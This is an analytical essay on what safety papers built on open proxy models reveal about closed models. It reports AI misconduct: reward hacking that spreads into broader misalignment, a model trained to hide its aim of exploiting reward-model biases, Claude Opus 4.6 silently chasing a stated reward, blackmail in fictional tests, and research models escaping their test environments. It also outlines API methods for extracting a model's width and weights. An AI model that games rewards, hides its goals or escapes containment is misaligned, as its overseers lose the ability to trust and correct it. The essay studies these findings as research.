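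A simplified version of their theory explains why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from a shared starting point by a small change δ. On any input, its output differs from the starting model's by about Jδ, where J records how sensitive the output is to each weight. A student at the same starting point that takes one small step towards the teacher's output changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two changes is

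δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

A student that starts from the same point as the teacher can't move away from it, whatever the input is about. This guarantee no longer holds if the student starts elsewhere, because its sensitivities are different.

Later work has weakened the link to ancestry. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the relationship between teacher and student in two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how much its preference had risen in those cases.

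| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |

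If an outsider checks only whether a trait transferred, one successful run favours "same model" over "unrelated model" by about 5 to 1 in Pythia (97/19) and 2.3 to 1 in OLMo (86/37). The size of the effect is better evidence, because a 30-point rise was common between copies of one Pythia model and very rare between unrelated models. In OLMo, sharing starting weights (those from before pretraining) made no difference once the training data differed, so the test is better at detecting a shared pretrained model than shared starting weights.

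The test also works only with sampled text such as the number lists. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities, copies of the same model no longer had a consistent advantage.

Other experiments still find a large difference between related and unrelated models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model that was good at counting letters passed some of this skill to another copy through its answers to ordinary instructions, raising the copy's accuracy from about 27% to as much as 60%. A Nemotron student stayed at about 9%, although direct training could raise it to 81%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to a direction in the teacher's activations that the student learns to imitate. These directions worked less well between Qwen and OLMo models than between two differently post-trained versions of OLMo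 3. The OLMo 3 pair is closer to the open and closed OpenAI models an outsider would compare.

To test gpt-oss, an outsider could tell o4-mini to love owls, have it generate numbers, and fine-tune gpt-oss on them. Control students would train on numbers that o4-mini generated without the instruction, and a Llama student would show how much of the trait passes to an unrelated model. The outsider would also need to check that gpt-oss can pick up a trait from a copy of itself, because *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that one model, Ministral, doesn't show the effect.

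The fine-tuning method can determine the result. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they updated all of its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only a very small set of added weights. An outsider using gpt-oss as the student can choose the method that works.

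Comparing two closed models is harder. Michelle Pokrass of OpenAI said on a podcast that the standard-size GPT-4.1 came from further training of an existing model, while the mini and nano versions were newly pretrained. Outsiders disagreed about whether the existing model was GPT-4o. A transfer test could provide evidence, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But OpenAI doesn't describe how the service trains models, so a failed transfer between GPT-4o and the standard-size GPT-4.1 might be due to the training method.

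A negative result on gpt-oss would be evidence against a shared pretrained model. But o4-mini could still have been the teacher in the distillation, because a student can learn from a teacher's outputs without inheriting any of its weights.

### When the proxy comes from another company

Examining Llama's vocabulary or weights mostly reveals facts about Meta. Zhang and colleagues' automated detector found six polluted tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, which is a clue to how Meta cleaned its Chinese data, but not how Anthropic cleaned Claude's. Checking whether Llama and Claude have a common ancestor would also be pointless, since nobody has suggested that they share any weights.

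The closed model can still affect a third-party proxy through text it wrote for the proxy's training, such as the Claude Opus 4.5 descriptions that Anthropic used to start training its open autoencoders. If the lab publishes this text, outsiders can read it; otherwise, they can try to make the proxy recite it. Barbero and colleagues' argument about distillation applies here too, because text from Claude may contain pieces of Claude's own training data.

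Ordinary prose also carries preferences between unrelated models more easily than lists of numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe an effect called phantom transfer. A teacher model with a hidden fondness for, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions, and researchers delete every answer that seems to refer to the country. Student models from other families still pick up the preference when trained on the remaining answers. Later investigations found that those answers contained subtle traces of the preference that people and language models could often identify.

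A Llama model trained on text written by Claude could acquire some of Claude's preferences. An outsider would have trouble recognising them, because the proxy also has habits from Meta's training and from whatever instructions Anthropic gave Claude for the writing task. Training a second copy of Llama on similar text by another author would help separate these influences. A lab could avoid exposing its closed model's preferences this way by having an open model write the training text, though the text would be somewhat worse.

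## How much can a rival learn this way that it could not learn elsewhere?

A rival can learn about a closed model without reading its owner's papers. It can query the model, train on its answers, hire people who built it, read its system card, or work on the same problems until it finds the same methods. Leakage from a proxy paper matters commercially only if the rival learns something it couldn't learn by these routes, or learns it sooner or for less money.

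### Measuring a closed model through its interface

In early 2024, two groups independently discovered how to measure a closed model's width with ordinary paid queries: Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, and Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Both used the model's last step, in which it multiplies its final activation h by the unembedding matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

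z = Wh

For a model like GPT-3.5, each list of scores z has about 100,000 entries, while h has only as many as the model's width, a few thousand. Every z is therefore a mixture of the same few thousand columns of W. An outsider who collects enough lists will find that each new one is a combination of earlier ones. The number of lists needed to reach that point equals the model's width.

OpenAI's interface didn't return the full list. It gave log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let users raise the score of any token they chose. Raising four unlikely tokens by a large amount B brings them into the top five beside the model's usual first choice, r. For each raised token i,

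z_i − z_r = y_i − y_r − B

where y is the log-probability that the interface returns. By working through the vocabulary four tokens at a time, an outsider can rebuild the whole list relative to r.

Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 such lists from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and found that the count levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They estimated the true width at about 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would push the count up. Carlini and colleagues measured five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed all five results were exactly right.

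| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of measuring it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 |

A width of 4,096 was a sensible guess for gpt-3.5-turbo, but it was still a guess, because some models, such as babbage-002, have widths that aren't powers of two. Carlini and colleagues left out the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. This protected little, since Finlayson and colleagues published their estimate for a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo in the same month.

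Knowing a model's width is of limited use to a rival. Most open models of that width have around 7 billion weights, so Finlayson and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about as many for each token, though its total could be much higher if it activates only some of its weights at a time. They argued that knowing the width wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last-layer matrix W for ada and babbage, up to an unavoidable ambiguity, for under $20, but saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) uses a toy network to explain the difficulty. In one matrix below the last layer, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights could change without affecting any output, because the network's inputs never used them.

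OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. Most providers now return the log-probability of only the token that the model produces, and no longer let users adjust scores, according to Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. Ellis and colleagues could still make rough estimates. They send strange prompts, such as mixtures of scripts and symbols, that make many next tokens about equally likely. They sample each prompt up to a million times, keep the tokens that appear for nearly all the prompts, and count independent lists much as before. To estimate depth, they time the model's responses to long prompts, because the delay grows roughly with the number of layers times the width times the square of the prompt's length.

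Ellis and colleagues tested the method only on open models with up to 30 billion weights. Across 32 of these, their width estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right in four cases. For models with at least 3 billion weights, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. The method typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens. Its timing measurements would be less reliable on a provider's mixed hardware.

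A rival can estimate a closed model's size much more cheaply by quizzing it. Models store only a few bits of factual knowledge per weight, so larger ones can answer more questions about obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions on subjects such as the founding years of little-known institutions, and used 93 open models to relate scores to size. The estimates for closed models have a 90% range of about a factor of three in either direction, so an estimate of one trillion weights means roughly 330 billion to 3 trillion. The method underestimates the size of models that refuse many questions. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) similarly derives lower bounds on size from how well models continue famous texts.

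These estimates are crude, but they are much better than readers' 2024 guesses about Claude 3 Sonnet's size. Li also compares the wrong answers that two models give to obscure questions. Models that share weights make up the same wrong answers unusually often, so an outsider could use this test on gpt-oss and o4-mini without fine-tuning either.

### Training on a closed model's answers

A rival may care more about a model's skills than its dimensions, and it can acquire some of those skills by distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built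 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. They could then reuse the examples without paying OpenAI again. Distillation isn't illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using outputs to build competing models.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, partly through intermediaries that got around geographic restrictions, and that distillation is the core of their strategy. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a common, neutral technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation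 claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*.

People closer to the industry also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The agencies base their view largely on the size and sophistication of the campaigns. That is good evidence that the companies valued the outputs, but it doesn't show how good their models would have been without them. Finding that out would require training comparable models with and without the distilled data. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, but DeepSeek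 had released R1 early that year, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

Even if distillation is only one factor among several, it gives a rival far more than a proxy paper does. The rival gets finished training examples that pass on a skill directly, so it doesn't need to understand how the original lab produced the skill. But it still depends on the stronger lab for the next advance, as the Shanghai researchers themselves warned.

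OpenAI's open model may have become a source of training data too. The NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot, one of the six companies, distilled. A company can run an open model on its own machines, where OpenAI cannot see or block its queries. But the same list includes GPT-5 and several Claude models, which are much more capable.

### System cards and rediscovery

Labs disclose some facts about their closed models directly. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Opus 4.6 that it rewarded the model for matching a wrong stored answer, and OpenAI disclosed in its safeguard announcement that safety reasoning has reached 16% of compute. A rival would learn nothing more about either fact from a proxy paper that only hinted at it.

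Rivals also find things out for themselves, as did the two groups that measured OpenAI's models in 2024 and the two that were testing inoculation prompting at the same time in 2025. Carlini and colleagues argued that malicious actors would probably have found the flaw in the interfaces even if no one had published it. If a rival would have found a method within six months anyway, a paper gives it at most a six-month head start. That may still be worth a lot when a lab releases several models a year.

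### Hiring, and what trade secret law protects

Former employees can tell a rival things that papers almost never report, such as which methods went into the product and which failed at full scale. US law gives labs limited power to stop this. xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). In June she dismissed an amended version and did not allow xAI to try again, finding that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

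The main federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects technical and business information if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means. Independent discovery and reverse engineering are both proper. According to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*, an owner who sues must explain what the secrets are, how it protected them and how the defendant got and used them. Suspicion isn't enough; in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v. OpenAI lawsuit*, litigator Sarah Tishler explains that xAI had to show that OpenAI actually received and used its secrets.

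Publishing a trade secret ends its legal protection, as the US Supreme Court stated in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A lab that publishes its settings for Llama keeps its rights over the different settings it uses on its closed model, because it hasn't disclosed those. But although it can sue an employee who leaves with a file of hyperparameters, it has no claim against a rival that guesses them correctly from the paper, since reading a paper and reasoning about it are lawful.

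Trade secret law can still protect a combination of public parts if the combination itself is secret and gives its owner an advantage, as a federal appeals court accepted in *Imperial Chemical Industries v. National Distillers* (1965). Training on invented documents, inoculation prompting and reinforcement learning are all publicly described, but the order in which a lab applies them, the amount of data it uses at each stage and the adjustments that stop one stage from undoing another may all be secret. Working these out may have taken hundreds of failed runs. Each proxy paper that reveals how two of the parts fit together weakens the protection a little, because a competitor may eventually be able to work out the rest easily.

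### What knowing that a method works is worth

A lab intends to share the method it publishes in a proxy paper, but the paper may also unintentionally reveal that the lab trusts the method enough to use it on its closed model. Knowing this helps a rival narrow its search for methods that work at full scale.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at the research group Epoch AI that gives some idea of how much work remains after the search. The researchers asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5's method didn't help.

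The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, which did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye credit Astra's score mostly to memory, but newer models are also more capable, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowing the method from that of greater research ability. In a separate run, the researchers held the model constant and gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper, which is much more than a hint, and it still fell short of the original result.

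A rival lab has human experts as well as agents, so it would probably make better use of what it read than agents alone would. Its agents may also become capable of this part of the work before other parts of research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents already make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. When a proxy paper comes with code, data and scores, reproducing the scores is such a task.

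The share of its costs that a rival saves by knowing which method works depends on how expensive the engineering is. In an invented example, a rival is considering ten published methods, exactly one of which would work in its own large model. Each full-scale trial costs $1 million, and building the successful method into its training system costs another $20 million. If the rival tests the methods in random order, it needs 5.5 trials on average and spends $25.5 million in total, including engineering. If it knew which method would work, it would need only one trial and would save $4.5 million, or about 18%.

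A hint with a likelihood ratio of three raises one method's chance from 10% to 25%. Testing that method first reduces the average number of trials to 4.75 and saves the rival $0.75 million, about 3% of the total. If each trial also cost $20 million, the same hint would save $15 million out of $130 million, or about 12%. Hints are therefore most valuable for methods that are expensive to test, such as changes to pretraining. Most safety papers that use proxies are about fine-tuning, where trials are cheap.

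### Do small hints add up?

One worry about leakage is that hints worth little individually could add up, because labs publish dozens of papers a year. Suppose a closed model's recipe depends on eight yes-or-no choices, and a rival starts with a 50% chance of being right about each. Its chance of getting all eight right is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. If hints from many papers justifiably raise its confidence in each choice to 70%, that chance rises to 0.7⁸, or about 5.8%, which is 15 times as high, though no single paper would appear responsible for the increase.

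Hints can also make the other routes more productive. For example, the gpt-oss embeddings helped an outsider choose which tokens to test on GPT-5. A company distilling Claude could learn from Anthropic's work on safety training that answers that give reasons teach more than bare refusals, and then ask Claude for explanations. A reader with a rough estimate of a model's width, from timing or a quiz, might also learn something from a published learning rate that would otherwise mean little.

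The same example also supports the view that leakage is negligible. Even with all the hints, the rival would have the wrong recipe 94% of the time, and on average it would get 5.6 of the eight choices right instead of four. A new employee who had worked on the recipe could tell the rival most of the choices in an afternoon, and the xAI rulings suggest that merely asking is lawful. The calculation also overstates how much the hints help, since it assumes that they are independent and cover every choice. Published papers hardly ever mention some choices, such as how much computing power to spend on each stage.

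The public complaints about lost secrets fit this second view better. The US agencies complain about copied outputs, and xAI complained about departing staff. Neither dispute involves a rival gaining an advantage from a safety paper that reported results only on a proxy model. The closest case is Moonshot's alleged use of GPT-oss-20b, where the gain would have come from the open model's answers and not from anything it revealed about a closed one. However, a gain from a paper would be much harder to notice. Distillation leaves millions of queries in a provider's logs, while a researcher who reads a paper and changes an experiment leaves no trace the lab could find and breaks no law that would give the lab a reason to look.

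The value of a hint also depends on who reads it. A large American lab can hire from its competitors, so it may learn little from their papers. A developer that has the money and engineers to act on a hint, but can't easily recruit from a leading lab, has more to gain and can read proxy papers for free.

### What withholding would cost

Withholding a paper would avoid giving hints to rivals, but it would also deny everyone else the method. A competitor that copies inoculation prompting, for example, gets models that cheat less, which a lab concerned about safety should want, and that may also be better at programming. The publishing lab loses some of its commercial lead, but fewer untrustworthy models end up in general use.

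Outsiders also improve on what labs publish. Independent developers have rebuilt Anthropic's natural language autoencoders on newer open models. Ellis and colleagues could tell providers that their new restrictions were incomplete only because the 2024 attacks were public. A lab that kept such work private would have to rely on its own staff to find the weaknesses.

Carlini and colleagues found a compromise that labs could copy. They told the affected companies first, deleted the weights they had extracted, and published the full method after OpenAI and Google had changed their interfaces. They withheld two numbers that readers didn't need in order to understand or test the attack. A lab writing a proxy paper could similarly publish the method, the code and the failures, but leave out details of the closed model's training run. The argument for withholding a whole paper is much stronger when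 the method itself could help someone build a dangerous model.

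## Can readers check claims about the closed model that were never replicated?

A paper built on a proxy usually also makes claims about the closed model, if only that the problem first appeared there. Readers can rerun the proxy experiment. If the lab offers no experiment on the closed model that outsiders can repeat, its claims about that model are unreplicated, and whether anyone can check them depends on what they are about.

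### What a check requires

Anyone can pay to use a closed model and test how it behaves, for as long as the developer offers that version. Checking what happens inside the model requires its weights. Checking why it behaves that way requires the training data, the reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks and grading programs it was trained on) and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The table applies this to some claims that Anthropic and OpenAI have made.

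| Claim about a closed model | What a check needs | Can outsiders do it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 gives even numbers when a prompt indicates that they earn a reward | Queries to the same version | In principle, while Anthropic serves it |
| Early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian | Queries to an unreleased checkpoint | No |
| Opus 4.6 showed signs of suspecting a test on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems | The weights and the trained tool that reads them | No |
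| Faulty fine-tuning data made Opus 4.6 switch languages | The data, a checkpoint and enough compute to retrain without the faulty pairs | No |
| Safety reasoning took up to 16% of compute in some OpenAI launches | Company records | No |

A developer could let outsiders check some of these claims without releasing the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. Black-box access, which is roughly what ordinary customers have, only lets them send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, or the ability to fine-tune the model without the usual filters. White-box access covers all the activations and gradients.

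Some important claims are about single events. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (2026), Holz credits the labs for reporting these incidents but points out that nobody outside the labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified them. Even full access to the weights might not be enough to check such claims, because a model may not do the same thing twice.

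### Testing outputs through the public interface

One example is enough to prove that a model can do something. Michaelov and colleagues generally advise scientists against using closed models, but therefore accept them for existence proofs. If a lab reports that its model sometimes blackmails people in a fictional scenario, an outsider can confirm this by getting a single blackmailing reply.

It is harder to confirm how often a model does something. Michaelov and colleagues describe a versioning problem, in which a developer changes a model without changing its name. For example, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. There is also a credit assignment problem, because customers query a whole product, including its undisclosed method of choosing each token, rather than the language model alone.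 Either problem could explain why an outsider gets a different rate from the lab.

Claims that a behaviour is rare require the most testing. Suppose a lab reports that its model does something harmful in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. To be 95% confident of this, an outsider would need about 30,000 conversations without a single case, since 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05. Those conversations would also have to resemble the ones the lab had in mind. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* adds that query limits can keep evaluators from collecting enough results, and that a product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do.

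### The odd-number experiment on Opus 4.6

An Anthropic experiment shows how a claim about outputs can be true and still fail a public test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave an odd number. They then added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) with a line of code that assigned a small reward to even numbers. With that prompt, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

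They warn in an appendix that the result is brittle and changes with small details of the prompt, the size of the stated reward, and even how the computer rounds numbers while running the model. They attribute its apparent failure to replicate on the public interface to particular sampling parameters, which control how a model chooses among likely next tokens. They add that such an artificial set-up may not produce robust behaviour anyway.

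This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't test it unless they know which parameters Anthropic used and can set them. Before the appendix appeared, an outsider who tried the prompt and got odd numbers couldn't have told whether the cause was different sampling, an updated model, a hidden component of the product or a mistake by the researchers. Still, the failure means that customers who send the same prompt shouldn't expect Opus 4.6 to chase the reward, whatever it did inside Anthropic.

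The more interesting half of the claim is about the model's internals. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into English, suggested that Opus 4.6 internally represented even numbers as rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and converted the edit back into a change in the model's activations. The model then gave more odd numbers than it did after a random change. Customers couldn't have checked this part, even if the public model had given even numbers every time.

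Michaelov and colleagues recommend using an open-weight model wherever possible. This is good advice for general questions about language models, and an outsider could use the autoencoders that Anthropic released to run the same experiment on Llama or Gemma. But that wouldn't help a reader whose question is about Claude, and Michaelov and colleagues make an exception for studies of a closed model itself. They also concede that open weights are sometimes insufficient. Researchers studying how training data affects behaviour may need the data, intermediate checkpoints, and several training runs that differ only in their random starting point.

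### The UK AI Security Institute's reproduction

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned reward hacking in its production environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this result with public models and tools. They didn't have Claude's weights or know the details of Anthropic's post-training or its environments.

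They used four models: Olmo 3 with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Olmo's developer publishes every stage of the model's training, so they could start, as Anthropic had, from a model that had not yet been through post-training. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models only in finished form. They built the environments from competition programming problems and deliberately left a few loopholes in the grading.

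The models learned about the loopholes in two ways. In the prompted setting, the researchers described the loopholes in the instructions and asked the model not to use them. In the document setting, they trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described the loopholes, and then on ordinary instruction-following. After that, they trained it with reinforcement learning, using prompts that didn't mention the loopholes. Some runs combined the two settings because of a configuration mistake.

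Reward hacking was easy to reproduce once the researchers made the problems harder and encouraged more exploration. In the prompted setting, all four models learned it under most of the training configurations they tried. In the document setting, both Olmo models learned it, but neither gpt-oss model did. The wider misalignment was much less consistent. The table gives the aggregate misalignment scores the researchers list for individual runs. The scores in the first row come from the prompted runs with the most egregious misalignment, so they are not typical of that setting.

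| Setting | Olmo 7B | Olmo 32B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted | 4.0%, 4.3% | 6.4% | 4.1% | Minimal increase |
| Documents | 12.8%, 10.0% | 6.3%, 5.7% | Did not learn to hack | Did not learn to hack |
| Both, by mistake | 10.1%, 14.8% | 5.6% | 2.3% | Lower than before training |

Most scores are between 4% and 15%, and a single test accounts for much of the total. In the document run where Olmo 7B scored 12.8%, it gave misaligned answers 65% of the time on a test called Frame Colleague, but no more than 5.5% of the time on any of the other three. The result for Olmo 7B is weaker still because the comparison model, which had the same training but no loopholes, also drifted slightly towards misalignment. Olmo 32B's increase in the document setting was statistically significant.

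These scores aren't on the same scale as Anthropic's. Golechha and colleagues found that the original grading, which worked well for Claude, marked confused or garbled answers from smaller models as misaligned. They replaced it with a stricter grader and dropped two of the six tests. The dropped tests still seem to count towards the average. In all 12 runs they list, the reported average is within 0.2 percentage points of the sum of the four remaining rates divided by six, as if the other two had scored zero. Dividing by four would raise the 12.8% to about 19%. Readers can see this because the Institute published the rates for each test, along with the models and transcripts.

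According to Golechha and colleagues, Anthropic found that training on the documents did not by itself make its model more misaligned, so the later increase could be attributed to reward hacking. In the Institute's experiments, however, document training significantly raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b before any reinforcement learning. Reward hacking can't explain the increase in gpt-oss-120b, which never learned to hack in the document setting. But the Institute trained on the invented documents alone, while Anthropic also tried mixing them with ordinary text, and training on the documents alone may have side effects that training on the mixture doesn't. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the original experiment to check whether this explains the different results.

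The Institute also found an effect that Anthropic's paper doesn't describe. Developers often add a penalty that stops a model from drifting too far from its starting point during reinforcement learning. When the researchers used a larger penalty, the models still hacked, but they more often wrote reasoning in which they appeared to solve the problem honestly, and they showed less misalignment on the tests. The researchers did too few runs to be sure of the cause. If the penalty is the cause, an ordinary training setting can change whether the result appears, and an outsider would have to match that setting to test Anthropic's claim fairly.

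A second attempt by outsiders has since found even less. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese open-weight model, on a more varied set of flawed environments and left out the invented documents. Both models became frequent reward hackers. Their scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Emphatically forbidding hacking, so that a model that hacked would be knowingly disobeying, made no difference.

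The models themselves are probably not the whole explanation, because Yudelson and Ivanov made both broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them on bad examples. They think the missing documents may matter, since documents could teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a bad character. They also concede that their reinforcement learning may have been too weak. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a much larger model might behave differently, that a handful of loopholes may be too easy to memorise, and that something in Anthropic's private training may make what a model learns generalise further.

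With this many possible explanations, the two attempts are weak evidence about whether Anthropic's own experiment went as reported. They are more useful for judging the general claim that reward hacking makes models misaligned. That effect now seems to depend on conditions nobody has established, so a developer can't safely assume that a model which cheats on programming tests will also be hostile elsewhere, or that it won't.

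### The auditing-game replication

Anthropic had similar trouble when Sheshadri and colleagues used Llama to rebuild its auditing-game model, the Claude Haiku 3.5 variant with the hidden aim of exploiting reward models' biases. They had access no outsider could match, including the original documents and colleagues who had worked on the original model, but they still replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation.

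The main result carried over to the Llama version, which exploited biases it had learned about from the documents but never practised exploiting. This suggests that it had picked up the general aim and not just a list of habits. Two methods of getting the original model to reveal that aim did not carry over. Asking it to write the user's side of the conversation had worked in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a third-person description of an assistant that behaves oddly had worked in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the finished Llama version, although its secrecy training never covered either situation.

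The sample sizes make one of these differences much more convincing than the other. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each technique 100 times. If the true rate were still 1.2%, they would see no confessions about 30% of the time (0.988^100), so a result near zero is hardly evidence of any change. If the true rate were still 11.4%, they would see none only about 1 time in 180,000.

The second technique therefore does work less well on the Llama version. Both techniques had worked at earlier stages of the Llama model's training and stopped working only after the last stage, which taught it to resist interrogation. That stage is the most likely reason for the difference, though Llama may also be better than Haiku at concealing its aim once trained to. In either case, the failure shows that a technique's success rate on one model with a hidden aim can be a poor guide to its success on another, and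 it doesn't cast doubt on the original 11.4%.

A third technique, by contrast, looked more promising on the Llama model than on the Haiku variant. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, and found a feature that became active when the Llama model exploited a bias. The autoencoder's developers had trained it only on ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated investigators a sparse autoencoder trained on general data, but it didn't reliably help the investigators discover the Haiku variant's hidden aim. The two tests aren't equivalent, because Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for and did not run a new auditing game. Still, someone who knew only the Llama result might well have been too optimistic about using the method on Claude.

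### How far a proxy result should move a reader

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a claim about a closed model even odds of being true. If it is true, an experiment on a proxy has an 80% chance of showing the same effect. If it is false, the chance is still 50%, because open models may show an effect that the closed model doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the reader's belief to

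0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62%

and a failure lowers it to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

In this example, a failure changes the reader's belief more than a success does only because a true claim would usually carry over to the proxy. When a proxy's training differs from the original in many unknown ways, true claims will often fail to carry over. If the proxy had a 50% chance of showing the effect when the claim was true and a 30% chance when it was false, a success would still raise belief from 50% to about 63%, but a failure would lower it only to 42%. The Institute's reproduction is closer to this case because the Institute had to guess so much of the training recipe.

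How much proxy results help also depends on how general the claim is. Results from Olmo and gpt-oss are direct evidence on a claim about models in general, such as "Reward hacking tends to make models misaligned." They would hardly change a reader's mind about a claim that describes one event at one company, such as "Our model became misaligned in this training run," because those results might be about equally likely whether or not that event took place. For the narrower claim, readers depend mainly on how careful and candid they think the lab is.

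A lab can also weaken its own evidence by choosing which proxy to publish. Suppose it tries three and reports only one that worked. With the first set of numbers, and independent outcomes, at least one of the three succeeds 99% of the time if the claim is true and 87.5% of the time if it is false. A reader who knew this should raise their confidence in the claim only from 50% to 53%, although the paper would look identical to the one that justified 62%. The lab could avoid this problem by reporting every proxy it tried, including the failures. Sheshadri and colleagues did something similar by reporting the two techniques that had stopped working, which makes their successful results more believable.

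An effect found in several model families, with different developers, data and training methods, is more likely to appear in another model, such as Claude, than an effect found repeatedly in one model. The first experiments on inoculation prompting provided this kind of support for supervised fine-tuning, using four families of open models. The evidence in reinforcement learning is more mixed. Golechha and colleagues tried several versions of the prompt on Olmo 7B, with one run for each, and on two of the tests the highest misalignment occurred with inoculation prompts. These single runs can't overturn Anthropic's result, but they also give outsiders no independent reason to believe that the technique protects Claude.

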